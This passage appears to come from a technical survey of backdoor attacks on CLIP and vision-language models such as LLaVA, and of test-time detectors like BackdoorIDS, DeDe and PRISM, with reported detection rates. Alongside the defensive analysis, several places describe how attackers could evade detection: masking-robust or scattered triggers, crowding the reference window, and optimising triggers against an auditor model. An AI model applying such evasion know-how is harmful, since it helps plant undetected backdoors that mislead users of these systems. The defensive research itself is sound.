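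*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports similar changes. It fine-tuned one copy of CLIP on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on images with a patch backdoor, then identified the concept that each attention head responded to. Adding the trigger changed these concepts considerably in the backdoored copy, mostly in the later layers, but left them largely unchanged in the clean copy.

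Triggers that cover the whole image fit the account less well because they act mainly through multi-layer perceptrons, which process each image position separately and do not redistribute attention. *GARD* (2026) also found a difference between whole-image and patch triggers by searching for small changes to clean images that would activate a backdoor. For a backdoor with a whole-image trigger, changes spread over the image raised the target class's probability by 30.61 percentage points, while changes confined to a patch raised it by 0.03. For a backdoor with a patch trigger, patch changes raised it by 3.43 points and spread-out changes by 0.11.

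Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), who also developed BackdoorIDS, revised its explanation in *DetectViT* after comparing where the different heads in a layer direct their attention. With an optimized patch on CLIP, the average cosine similarity between the heads' attention patterns peaked at 0.998 for triggered images and 0.878 for clean ones, so nearly all heads attended to the same place in triggered images. With a whole-image trigger on another CLIP encoder, a test based on this similarity detected nothing. Triggered images instead differed from clean ones in how unevenly the heads spread their attention, with some covering much of the image and others concentrating on a few spots.

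BackdoorIDS only requires that the trigger dominate the embedding and then lose its effect fairly suddenly as the image is masked, whichever parts of the encoder are responsible. He and colleagues propose counting affected heads instead, which should work better on patch triggers than on whole-image ones.

### Triggers that produce no usable jump

In the DetectViT tests, Huang and colleagues also ran BackdoorIDS on five more attacks, this time all on vision transformers:

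| Attack | Test set | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Traffic signs | 96.0% | 17.1% |
| Drupe | Traffic signs | 95.1% | 22.1% |
| Optimized blended trigger on CLIP | ImageNet | 45.0% | 12.8% |
| Label-consistent (poisoned images keep their correct labels) | Tiny ImageNet | 14.6% | 25.5% |
| Low-frequency (a smooth pattern without fine detail) | Tiny ImageNet | 0.0% | 26.0% |

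BackdoorIDS transferred well to the transformer versions of BadEncoder and Drupe, but it missed more than half of the images with the optimized blended trigger. Against the last two attacks, it flagged a smaller share of triggered images than of clean ones. DetectViT, which uses attention weights, caught 93% to 99% of triggered images in the last three rows, with false positive rates of 0.6% to 7.1%.

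Huang and colleagues suggest that low-frequency triggers leave embeddings largely indistinguishable from those of clean images. If that were the whole explanation, BackdoorIDS would have flagged about 26% of the triggered images, as it did with clean images. It flagged none, so the triggered images must differ from clean ones in a way that makes them more likely to form a single cluster.

This could happen in at least two ways. The trigger may be so fragile that masking the first few cells disables it. The jump would then fall among the first five embeddings, where it would inflate $\tilde P$ and the radius instead of splitting the cluster. Or the trigger may still work with three quarters of the image masked, so the embedding stays near its starting point throughout. Comparing $\tilde P$ for triggered and clean images would distinguish these cases, since triggered images would have an unusually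 large $\tilde P$ in the first and an unusually small one in the second.

An attacker could also deliberately design a trigger that survives masking. One way is to include partly masked copies of the poisoned images in training, so the encoder learns to respond to whatever remains of the trigger. Another is to scatter 16 copies of a small patch over the image, each inside one cell of the grid, and train the encoder to respond to any one of them. With three quarters of the cells masked at random, at least one copy would be intact in about 99% of images.

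Huang and colleagues did not test BackdoorIDS against attackers who adapt to it in this way. Shifting the grid by a random amount for each image would make it harder to fit a patch inside a single cell, but would not help against a trigger trained to survive masking in general. Masking up to 90% of the image would catch some of these triggers. Masking much more than that would not work, because the embeddings of clean images also begin to jump and the false positive rate rises steeply.

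## Comparing the image with clean data or with a second model

BackdoorIDS compares an image only with masked copies of itself, so it misses any trigger that survives the masking. A defender who has clean images, or a second model from a different source, can make other comparisons. That defender may also be able to replace the suspect encoder, so these methods are worth running only where replacing it is impractical.

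### Distance to the nearest neighbors

Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that the embedding of a poisoned image in CLIP's training data tends to have few others near it. The rough model used for BackdoorIDS, in which the trigger accounts for 78% of a triggered embedding's squared length, shows why. Suppose the trigger part is at right angles to all clean embeddings, and a photo's embedding has a cosine of 0.7 with its closest neighbors. Adding the trigger to the photo reduces that cosine to $0.7\sqrt{0.22}\approx 0.33$. For vectors of length 1, this increases the distance from 0.77 to 1.16.

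The simplest score is therefore the distance $d_k(x)$ from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in some set of reference embeddings, with large values suspicious. The trouble is that a clean photo of a rare subject is also far from everything else. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing the image's distance with the same distance for each of its neighbors. With $N_k(x)$ for the $k$ nearest neighbors of $x$:

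$$\mathrm{SLOF}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

A value near 1 means that the image is about as isolated as its neighbors are.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) goes one step further and turns the ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. Where the data locally fill $m$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^m$. An image 1.2 times as isolated as its neighbors is then in a region 1.4 times sparser if $m=2$, but 6.2 times sparser if $m=10$. DAO uses the local dimension around each neighbor as an exponent:

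$$\mathrm{DAO}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\left(\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)},\qquad \mathrm{LID}(o)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{d_i(o)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{-1}$$

LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality. In high dimensions most neighbors are almost as far away as the $k$-th, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large.

Here is an invented example with $k=3$ and a local dimension of 4 everywhere:

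| Image | Distance to third neighbor | Same distance for its neighbors | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo, common subject | 0.60 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Clean photo, rare subject | 0.90 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Triggered photo | 0.90 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.75 | 1.40 | 4.07 |

Unlike distance alone, SLOF and DAO can distinguish a clean photo of a rare subject from a triggered photo. Huang, Erfani and colleagues set thresholds to catch 95% of poisoned images and found many more false positives with a vision transformer encoder than with a ResNet-50.

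### When images arrive one at a time

These scores were designed for someone who has the training data and compares each image with a random batch of it. This works as long as poisoned images are rare. If a batch contains $m$ triggered images, each has the other $m-1$ nearby. As long as $m\le k$, its $k$-th neighbor is a clean image, and the distance to it is large. Once $m$ exceeds $k$, the $k$-th neighbor is another triggered image, so the triggered images look like an ordinary dense group.

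The accidental backdoor that Huang, Erfani and colleagues found in Conceptual Captions shows how much the random batches help. It comes from 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, according to the README for their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*. In the full dataset, each picture would have hundreds of close neighbors. But these pictures make up only about 0.03% of the dataset, so a random batch of 1,000 images would contain 0.3 of them on average.

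The README acknowledges that the team did not test detection at inference, though it expects the method to remain effective. Its demonstration compares each incoming batch with itself, and it recommends a small clean reference set if triggered images might be common. With such a set, the procedure is simple:

1. Encode the clean images once, and store $d_k$ and the local dimension for each.
2. Encode the incoming image and find its $k$ nearest neighbors in the set.
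3. Compute SLOF or DAO, and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

With 10,000 reference images and embeddings of 512 numbers, step 2 takes about 5 million multiplications, far fewer than encoding the image does.

Detecting triggered images at inference is easier in one respect than screening training data. A clean reference set contains no triggered images, so a triggered image has no neighbors of its own kind, however many the attacker sends. An operator who uses recent traffic as the reference loses this advantage. With a window of 1,000 images and $k=16$, the value in the README's sample code, an attacker could hide triggered images by sending 17 of them, so that each has the other 16 as neighbors. Huang, Erfani and colleagues deal with this crowding by raising $k$ to 256, but the attacker would then need only 257 images, about a quarter of the window.

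Detection at inference is harder in other respects. When screening training data, a random batch of that data already resembles the image under test, but at inference an operator has to collect a reference set that resembles the service's traffic. If the set consists of vacation photos, a clean X-ray may look like an outlier. On Conceptual Captions with no planted poison, the detector also gave high scores to placeholder pictures that had replaced expired images. Error screens and blank uploads might also score high in a live service.

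An attacker can keep triggered images from being outliers. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) found that, in plots of embeddings, images triggered by BadEncoder formed a separate group, while those triggered by Drupe mixed with clean ones. Distances between images are also of little use if the attacker leaves the image encoder intact and shifts the text embeddings, as *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes for backdoors in prompt-tuned CLIP.

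Someone with a clean reference set still needs the suspect encoder, because a few thousand pictures are enough to estimate distances but far too few to train a CLIP model. Even Bansal and colleagues' fine-tuning needed far more data, as well as access to the weights. Someone who has the original training data is better off screening it and retraining, if they can afford to.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

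Hou and colleagues' own detector, DeDe, uses clean data to train a decoder, a network that reconstructs images from their embeddings. If the encoder maps a cat image containing the trigger to the embedding of an airplane, the decoder should not be able to reconstruct the cat from that embedding.

An embedding alone holds too little detail to rebuild any image well, so the decoder also gets a few small pieces of the original. Write $f$ for the suspect encoder, $M$ for a random mask, $h_e$ for a network that encodes the visible pieces and $h_d$ for the decoder. The reconstruction error is

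$$\ell(x)=\big\lVert x-h_d\big(f(x),\,h_e(M\odot x)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

1. Collect auxiliary images. They need no labels, and up to 1% of them may carry the trigger.
2. Hide 90% of each image, and train $h_e$ and $h_d$ to minimize the average error. The suspect encoder stays frozen.
3. When an image arrives, hide 99% of it and compute the error.
4. Flag the image if the error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training.

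Hiding more of the image at test time forces the decoder to rely on the embedding, but it also makes clean images harder to rebuild. The factor of 1.5 has to be large enough to allow for that extra error. Whether it is depends on the images, so an operator should measure the false positive rate instead of trusting the default.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on encoders trained on images alone and on CLIP with a vision transformer. They trained the decoder either on images from the dataset used to plant the backdoor or on STL-10, a public set of small photos. The AUROCs, with triggers on half of the test images and then on 1% of them, were:

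| Attack | Half triggered: attack's dataset | Half triggered: STL-10 | 1% triggered: attack's dataset | 1% triggered: STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| CTRL (faint frequency pattern) | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.853 |
| Drupe | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| Patch on CLIP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.903 | 0.936 |

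DeDe's best results here are on Drupe and the CLIP patch. The Drupe result is more impressive because Drupe's embeddings mix with clean ones and would be hard to detect by distance.

The CTRL figures are less useful to a defender because Hou and colleagues changed the training for this attack. They hid less of each image and added the embeddings of random noise, since CTRL's triggered embeddings fall outside the range of normal ones. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have no reason to make those changes.

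It is unclear from these numbers how much the auxiliary data matter. For BadCLIP (Liang), switching to STL-10 lowers the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.798 in one test and raises it from 0.903 to 0.936 in the other. AUROC shouldn't depend on the share of triggered images, and the gap between 0.798 and 0.936 is about five times the sampling error expected with 100 triggered images. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the decoder's training run.

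Another team's results suggest that DeDe's performance depends on the setup. Huang and colleagues used DeDe as a baseline for BackdoorIDS, with STL-10 as the auxiliary set. It caught 69.9% of Drupe's triggered images and flagged 20.9% of clean ones, whereas Hou and colleagues had reported 92.1% and 7.9% with the same auxiliary set. The two teams used different encoders and test images, and anyone who applies DeDe to a new encoder will face similar differences. DeDe also did worse on BadCLIP (Liang) in Huang and colleagues' tests than in its own paper.

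Part of the gap may come from the threshold. In Hou and colleagues' test with half the images triggered, the true and false positive rates add up to about 100% in almost every case. For BadEncoder they are 93.1% and 6.9%, and for BadCLIP (Liang) they are 85.0% and 14.9%. A threshold that flags half of the images would produce this pattern. Choosing that threshold requires knowing that half are triggered, so an operator who uses the rule of 1.5 times the training error should not expect the same rates.

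The rebuilt pictures also only partly match the cat-and-airplane account. For the patch on CLIP, the decoder produced something close to the original image with a grid of damaged pixels, rather than an image of the target class. The damage was enough to raise the error. This suggests that DeDe sometimes detects embeddings unlike any in the decoder's training data. A trigger optimized to produce embeddings like those of real target images would remove that signal, leaving only the mismatch between content and embedding.

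Hou and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on top of the encoders, with triggers on 1% of the classifiers' training images. BadCLIP (Liang) then succeeded 98.3% of the time, and filtering both the training and the test images with DeDe reduced this to 30.5%. When the classifier's training images were clean, the attack succeeded only 11.7% of the time even without a detector, close to the 10.2% measured on an encoder with no backdoor.

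Training the decoder on 50,000 small images took 71 minutes on one RTX 4090. It requires the encoder's output for each image but not its weights, so it would work on a service that returns embeddings. These modest requirements are the best reason to use DeDe instead of replacing or repairing the encoder, because 50,000 images without captions aren't enough to train a new CLIP, and a user with only API access can't fine-tune the existing one.

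### Auditing the prediction with a second model

A trusted model can check more directly whether anything in the picture supports the suspect model's label. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* that defenders should rely on such checks instead of looking for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model. An attacker who controls the training can suppress those signs. Tests that damage the image, like SCALE-UP and TeCo, also fail when the trigger is a natural feature of the photo, because damage affects that trigger in the same way as any other feature.

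Their method, PRISM, uses CLIP to audit another model, in most of their tests an ordinary image classifier. It works as follows:

1. The suspect model classifies the image and returns a label $\hat y$.
2. CLIP gives every class a score $S_i$, the average of two similarities. One compares the image with the caption of the class, the other with a prototype, the mean embedding of earlier images that PRISM accepted as members of the class.
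3. PRISM computes how well $\hat y$ does against its best rival, $\Delta=\exp\big(S_{\hat y}-\max_{i\neq\hat y}S_i\big)$.
4. If $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold for that class, the label stands, and the image updates the prototype and the threshold. Otherwise CLIP's label replaces it.

The threshold for class $k$ depends on the mean $\mu_k$, standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and skewness $\gamma_k$ of the margins accepted so far:

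$$\tau_k=\mu_k+\Big(\zeta+\frac{\gamma_k}{6}(\zeta^2-1)\Big)\sigma_k,\qquad \zeta=-2$$

With zero skewness, this threshold is two standard deviations below the mean. Suppose a suspect model labels a triggered dog photo "banana", and CLIP's scores are 0.27 for dog and 0.18 for banana. Then $\Delta=e^{-0.09}=0.91$. If the images already accepted as bananas have a mean $\Delta$ of 1.05, a standard deviation of 0.03 and a skewness of 0.4, the threshold is $1.05-1.8\times0.03\approx1.00$. PRISM rejects the label because 0.91 is below this threshold.

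Averaged over 11 attacks, Xu and colleagues measured:

| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of CLIP alone | 86.7% | 25.1% |
| Accuracy of the suspect alone | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Accuracy with PRISM | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| Attack success, suspect alone | 96.4% | 79.0% |
| Attack success with PRISM | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| True positive rate | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| False positive rate | 5.8% | 6.8% |

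The true positive rate counts only triggered images that fooled the suspect, and the false positive rate only clean images that it classified correctly.

The traffic-sign column shows why the margin is useful. Flagging every image on which the two models' labels disagree would flag at least 73% of clean signs, because the suspect model labels 98.0% of them correctly and CLIP only 25.1%. PRISM instead adjusts its threshold to the margin that is usual for each sign. If the correct caption for a sign usually scores 0.02 below the best other caption, a triggered image whose label scores 0.08 below still stands out.

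The auditing model therefore learns partly from images that the suspect model has labeled. When Xu and colleagues switched off these updates on traffic signs, attack success rose from 3.4% to 23.7%. An attacker might try to corrupt the updates by flooding the service with triggered images, but attack success stayed below 20% even when more than 90% of images were triggered.

PRISM raises more false alarms than its threshold suggests. If margins followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of clean images would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. The actual rate is probably higher in part because PRISM leaves rejected images out of its statistics. Without the lowest margins, the mean rises and the spread shrinks, so the threshold moves up and rejects more images. Under a normal distribution, and ignoring the skewness term, the false alarm rate settles at about 4%.

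The strongest evidence for Xu and colleagues' argument comes from attacks with natural triggers. On CIFAR-10, one such attack succeeded every time against SCALE-UP or TeCo, but 4.4% of the time against PRISM. But PRISM's false positive rate for that attack was 19.6%, and it reached 39.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

Some triggers also fool the auditor. Xu and colleagues wrote "Plane" in red in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, with airplanes as the target class. CLIP alone classified 60.1% of them as airplanes, and the attack success rate with PRISM rose from 1.3% to 15.6%. The researchers excluded triggers that add visible features of the target class, reasoning that such an image partly belongs to that class. This reasoning doesn't cover faint perturbations that people can't see but that push a public CLIP model toward the target. An attacker who guesses which model is the auditor could optimize one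 trigger against both models.

### How independent the second model has to be

The auditor can have a backdoor, as long as it doesn't respond to the same trigger as the suspect. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when both models share a trigger. They planted one in a classifier for tissue images and in QuiltNet, a CLIP-like model for the same field, using Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP for QuiltNet. With QuiltNet as the auditor, the attack on the classifier succeeded 98.4% of the time, as if there were no audit.

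Two models can share a trigger without any such plan. Web datasets overlap, and an attacker who buys an expired domain poisons every dataset that links to it. The birthday-cake backdoor is a natural example. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found the pictures in a version of Conceptual Captions with about 3 million pairs, and recovered the trigger from a model trained on the 12-million-pair version. According to the README, 98.8% of ImageNet photos matched the birthday-cake caption once the trigger was added. Two encoders with different names and publishers may therefore still agree on a triggered image, so checking where their training data came from is more informative than checking who published them.

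### Teaching a clean CLIP to recognize triggers

*Proactive Adversarial Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2024) uses a clean CLIP, without the suspect model, to classify images as "clean" or "backdoored" by appearance. With the ordinary prompt "a photo of", accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 50% and 54%, little or no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

They therefore replaced the three words of the prompt with three vectors and trained those on examples, keeping both encoders frozen. The training set contained clean images and equal numbers of images with five kinds of trigger. The test set contained clean images and the same images with a sixth kind. The accuracies on the unseen trigger were:

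| Unseen trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 96.1% | 94.9% | 76.5% |
| Trojan square | 96.4% | 95.7% | 78.5% |
| Optimized, small changes to many pixels (l2-inv) | 93.9% | 94.4% | 78.8% |
| Optimized, changes to few pixels (l0-inv) | 96.5% | 87.0% | 73.7% |
| BadNets square | 75.5% | 85.0% | 70.9% |
| BadNets pixels | 58.9% | 60.4% | 62.8% |

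Accuracy averages about 86% over the six triggers on each dataset. Half the test images were triggered, so the mean of the miss rate and the false positive rate is about 14%. That is too high for a service where triggers are rare, and accuracy falls further on unfamiliar images (last column). The detector can barely pick up a trigger of a few pixels, probably because it hardly changes a clean CLIP's embedding.

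Like BDetCLIP, Stein and colleagues' detector is a linear classifier. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the embeddings of the two trained prompts, it flags an image when $v\cdot(T_2-T_1)>0$. Unlike BDetCLIP, it takes $v$ from a clean encoder, in which the trigger has no special effect. It therefore has to rely on the visible traces of the pattern, without the large backdoor-induced shift that BDetCLIP can use. However, it can screen inputs to any model, including a service that returns only a class name.

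### When a trusted model is no substitute

Anyone who can audit a suspect encoder with a trusted model can also use the trusted model by itself. That would be a reasonable choice on CIFAR-10, where CLIP alone had an accuracy of 86.7% and an attack success rate of 0.4%. Keeping the suspect encoder and running PRISM was 6.5 percentage points more accurate, but it requires maintaining a second system.

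On traffic signs, the trusted model was good enough for auditing even though it was nearly useless as a classifier. Results on medical images were similar. When Xu and colleagues used CLIP to audit the backdoored QuiltNet, QuiltNet's attack success rate fell from 98.1% to 3.2% and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 79.2%, while CLIP alone had an accuracy of 53.7%. This is their only test in which the audited model is a vision-language encoder. They then used the audited QuiltNet to check the tissue classifier, which kept 95.8% accuracy with an attack success rate of 4.5%. Auditing the classifier directly with CLIP gave 87.9% accuracy and an attack success rate of 3.5%.

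An operator may also keep a suspect encoder because other parts of the system depend on its embeddings. Two encoders map the same photo to unrelated vectors, so switching requires encoding the whole collection again and retraining every classifier built on the old vectors. A detector can protect the service until that work is done.

For a general-purpose encoder with nothing built on it yet, there is rarely a good reason. Anyone can download OpenAI's original CLIP for free.

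## Using detectors in retrieval, captioning and prompt-tuned models

Nearly all the tests described so far sorted images into a fixed list of classes, but many systems built on CLIP have no list. A photo library compares its pictures with whatever a user types, and a captioning model feeds the image encoder's output to a language model. Other systems only store the embeddings, for example to train their own classifiers on them. Some detectors still work without a list of classes, while others need a substitute for it.

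### What each detector needs

STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo and PatchProcessing all need a label that can change when the image is altered. An operator with CLIP's text encoder can get one by classifying images against a list of classes, such as ImageNet's, used only for detection. If the attacker's target is missing from that list, triggered images would still tend to share a label because their embeddings are similar, but the top class would lead by less, so the label would flip more easily.

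BDetCLIP can use the same borrowed list. BackdoorIDS, DeDe and the nearest-neighbor scores need no text at all.

| Detector | Text search | Captioning | Stored embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo, PatchProcessing | With a borrowed class list | With a rule for when two captions agree | With a classifier trained on the embeddings |
| BDetCLIP | With a borrowed class list | With a matching text encoder | With a matching text encoder |
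| Subspace Detection | With a borrowed class list | With a matching text encoder and rewordings of each caption | With a matching text encoder and a class list |
| PRISM | With a borrowed class list | With a trusted model that scores captions | With a classifier to audit |
| BackdoorIDS | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the encoder is available |
| SLOF, DAO, DeDe | With reference or auxiliary images | With reference or auxiliary images | With reference or auxiliary images |

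Most of these adaptations are untested. Captioning is the hardest case for label-based tests, because two captions can differ in every word and still describe the same scene. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) gives this as the reason methods made for classifiers often do poorly on models that generate text. It also describes ToT, which rewords the user's prompt and checks whether the meaning of the answer stays abnormally stable. ToT needs a triggered image, so it can't be used to inspect a model before use, but a test-time detector gets the triggered image from the attacker.

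LLaVA, a widely used open model that answers questions about images, contains CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. An operator could add the text encoder from OpenAI's original release. This should work if the attacker changed only the image encoder and left its behavior on clean images unchanged, but the operator would need to check that captions still match clean images.

### Does a backdoor carry over from one use to another?

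Xiang and colleagues kept each backdoored model fixed and changed only how it was used. They rebuilt five published attacks on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder and ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10.

Before measuring anything, they specified which output the system reads (the image embedding, the text embedding or the similarity between the two), how the trigger enters, what counts as success for the attacker and which test cases to use. For rankings, they added a clean result for comparison. If the trigger couldn't enter or success couldn't be defined, they marked the combination "not applicable" instead of scoring it zero.

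| Backdoor | Zero-shot classification | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
| Carlini and Terzis's attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 |

The first two columns give attack success rates, where chance is about 0.1. The top three backdoors transfer fully from one kind of classification to the other because both use the poisoned image encoder. The encoder swap that traced Carlini and Terzis's backdoor to the image encoder also traced BadEncoder and BadCLIP (Liang) to it.

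The near-zero scores in the retrieval column do not show that triggered images are harmless in a search engine. Classification and retrieval use the same similarity score, so if an encoder labels triggered images "airplane" 99.9% of the time, a search among the same ten captions would return the airplane caption just as often. The low scores probably result from how the test inserts the trigger or defines success.

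Xiang and colleagues' retrieval tests on COCO, a set of captioned everyday photos, have a clearer limitation. The tests add the string "xbtd" to the text query, but the four backdoors with image triggers were not trained on that string, so they all score exactly zero.

Here is what could happen in a photo library, with invented cosines:

| Stored photo | Search for "banana" | Search for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
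| Clean banana photo | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Clean dog photo | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Dog photo with the trigger | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The triggered photo ranks first in a search for bananas and below the genuine match in a search for dogs. An attacker could use this to promote or hide a picture. Since the trigger is in the stored picture, the operator can run the detector once, when the picture enters the library, rather than for every search. Even a slow detector may therefore be practical.

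The result for ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons captions instead of images, is also less informative than it looks. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports that its backdoor ranked the target first in up to 98.68% of cases. In Xiang and colleagues' rebuilt version, the target made the top five in only 7.5% of cases, or 21.5% with the best of eight variants. The attack may fail to carry over because the rebuilt version was already weak.

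Xiang and colleagues also built their own attack, BadTextTower, which changes only the text encoder and puts the trigger in the query. On COCO, the share of searches with a target as the top result rose by 52.5 percentage points under this attack. None of the detectors covered here would catch it, because the images contain no trigger. A service that accepts queries from strangers would need a separate check on the text.

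### Where the detector should sit

A detector for backdoors in the image encoder naturally belongs directly after that encoder. One detector there can protect a classifier, a search index and a captioning model that share the encoder.

An attacker can also change parts of a captioning model other than the image encoder. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, list earlier attacks that alter the language model and the projector, the small network that converts image features into input for the language model. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains only the projector of LLaVA-1.5, on 6,000 images of which 5% are poisoned, and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

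In such a model, the encoder has no backdoor, so BackdoorIDS would find no backdoor effect to remove. It would have to track the projector's output instead. If the backdoor is in the language model, it acts after the projector, so the detector has to use the answers.

The safest place for the detector is therefore after the last component of uncertain origin, but detection there can take much longer. Huang and colleagues measured 9.9 seconds per answer for LLaVA-1.5. At that speed, captioning BackdoorIDS's 192 or so masked copies one after another would take more than half an hour. An operator who can confirm that the projector and language model come from a trusted source, and that only the encoder is suspect, can avoid this delay by placing the detector directly after the encoder.

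### BackdoorIDS on LLaVA-1.5

Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, puts the backdoor only in the image encoder. LLaVA's developers kept CLIP's encoder frozen when they built the model, and a similar model built on a backdoored encoder inherits the backdoor.

The target of BadVision is a particular picture instead of a class. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker keeps a clean encoder fixed and computes a faint noise pattern that moves the features of any image toward those of the target picture.
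2. The attacker keeps the pattern fixed and fine-tunes the encoder to complete the move. The same training teaches the encoder to ignore other noise patterns and to treat clean images as before.

The language model then describes the target picture in its own words, and keeps doing so when the user asks follow-up questions. Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99%.

Ordinary poisoning gives an attacker much less control over the details. With one CLIP encoder, Carlini and Terzis's attack raised the average similarity between triggered COCO images and a target picture only from 0.232 to 0.265, and BadCLIP (Liang) raised it only to 0.244. A backdoor that reliably changes a class label may therefore be unable to make a captioning model describe a chosen scene.

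Huang and colleagues tested three detectors against BadVision on LLaVA-1.5, with an airplane as the target. They counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned an airplane. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and treated every flagged image as a failure.

| Detector | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Time added per image | Attack success | Caption quality |
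|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 99% | 85.30 |
| BackdoorIDS | 97% | 23.78% | 3.2 s | 3% | 68.68 |
| PatchProcessing | 41% | 27.54% | 15.1 s | 58% | 62.11 |
| DeDe | 7% | 29.68% | 1.0 s | 93% | 59.69 |

BackdoorIDS is clearly the best of the three detectors and makes each answer take about a third longer. It detected 97% of triggered images, but the test included only 100 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%. It also flagged about 452 of the 1,900 clean images, so few captioning services could reject every flagged image.

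The fall in caption quality suggests that the clean images BackdoorIDS flags tend to be ones LLaVA already describes poorly. If flagged images score zero, the clean images that passed must have averaged about 90 before detection, and the flagged ones about 70. The same calculation for DeDe and PatchProcessing gives 86 and 84 for the flagged images, close to the overall average.

DeDe flagged a smaller share of triggered images than of clean ones. Huang and colleagues attribute its weak result to the complexity of COCO photos, which are harder to reconstruct than small, simple images. Complexity could explain the false alarms, but it alone should affect clean and triggered images equally, so the trigger must also have made the reconstruction error smaller, or at least less likely to exceed the threshold.

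Repairing images worked less well here than rejecting them. SampDetox, which adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with an image-generating model, left an attack success rate of 44%. Caption quality was 67.59, slightly lower than with BackdoorIDS.

BackdoorIDS may do well on BadVision partly because the attack's second stage trains the encoder not to respond to other noise patterns. Such an encoder may stop responding to the trigger once enough of it is gone, which would produce the abrupt jump that BackdoorIDS detects. The result doesn't extend to all optimized triggers that cover the whole image, since BackdoorIDS caught only 45% of images with another such trigger on CLIP.

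### How a backdoor in prompt-tuned CLIP works

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a set of classes without changing either encoder. In a version called CoCoOp, a small network, the meta-net, computes several vectors from each image. These replace the words "a photo of a" in front of every class name. With $h(x)$ for these vectors, $c_i$ for the name of class $i$, and $f_I$ and $f_T$ for the two encoders, the score of class $i$ is

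$$s_i(x)=\cos\big(f_I(x),\ f_T(\{h(x),c_i\})\big)$$

The text embeddings now depend on the image, which gives an attacker a second way to change the prediction. BadCLIP (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses this by training the meta-net together with a trigger of faint noise. A company that pays someone else to tune its model could receive this backdoor even though both encoders are unchanged.

Xiang and colleagues found that the attack needs both the trigger and the backdoored prompt. It succeeded every time with both, but only at chance level with the trigger and a clean prompt (9.98%) or with the backdoored prompt and no trigger (10.02%).

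This makes one entry in their main table hard to explain. They report complete success for BadCLIP (Bai) with a classifier trained on image embeddings, which involves no prompt. They also describe the attack's original test as "downstream classification", so the entry may repeat the result from the test with the prompt in place. The entry is therefore not reliable evidence that this backdoor spreads through image embeddings.

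### Can detectors find it?

*CLIP-Inspector* argues that methods which look for a backdoor in the encoders must fail here, because the trigger changes the image embedding only slightly. In a plot, the embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlap. The trigger changes the meta-net's output much more. That output forms a tight cluster for triggered images and moves the text embeddings toward the attacker's goal.

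Niu and colleagues, however, report that several test-time detectors work very well on the same attack. For BDetCLIP, they left the class descriptions unchanged and put the learned vectors in front of the unrelated sentences. The AUROCs were 0.977 for BDetCLIP, 0.987 for STRIP, 0.976 for SCALE-UP and 0.428 for TeCo.

The two papers tested different things:

| | CLIP-Inspector | Niu and colleagues |
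|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this model have a backdoor? | Does this image carry a trigger? |
| Access | All weights and about 1,000 unlabeled images | Embeddings, the learned prompt and the incoming image |
| Scale | 50 models on ten datasets, with four attacks | One attack on Caltech101, with "Face" as the target |
| Result | AUROC of 0.973 over models | AUROC of 0.977 over images |

The similar AUROCs are a coincidence, since one is computed over models and the other over images. *CLIP-Inspector* also sets test-time detectors aside because they can't screen a model before it goes into use. It includes no experiment in which STRIP or BDetCLIP fails.

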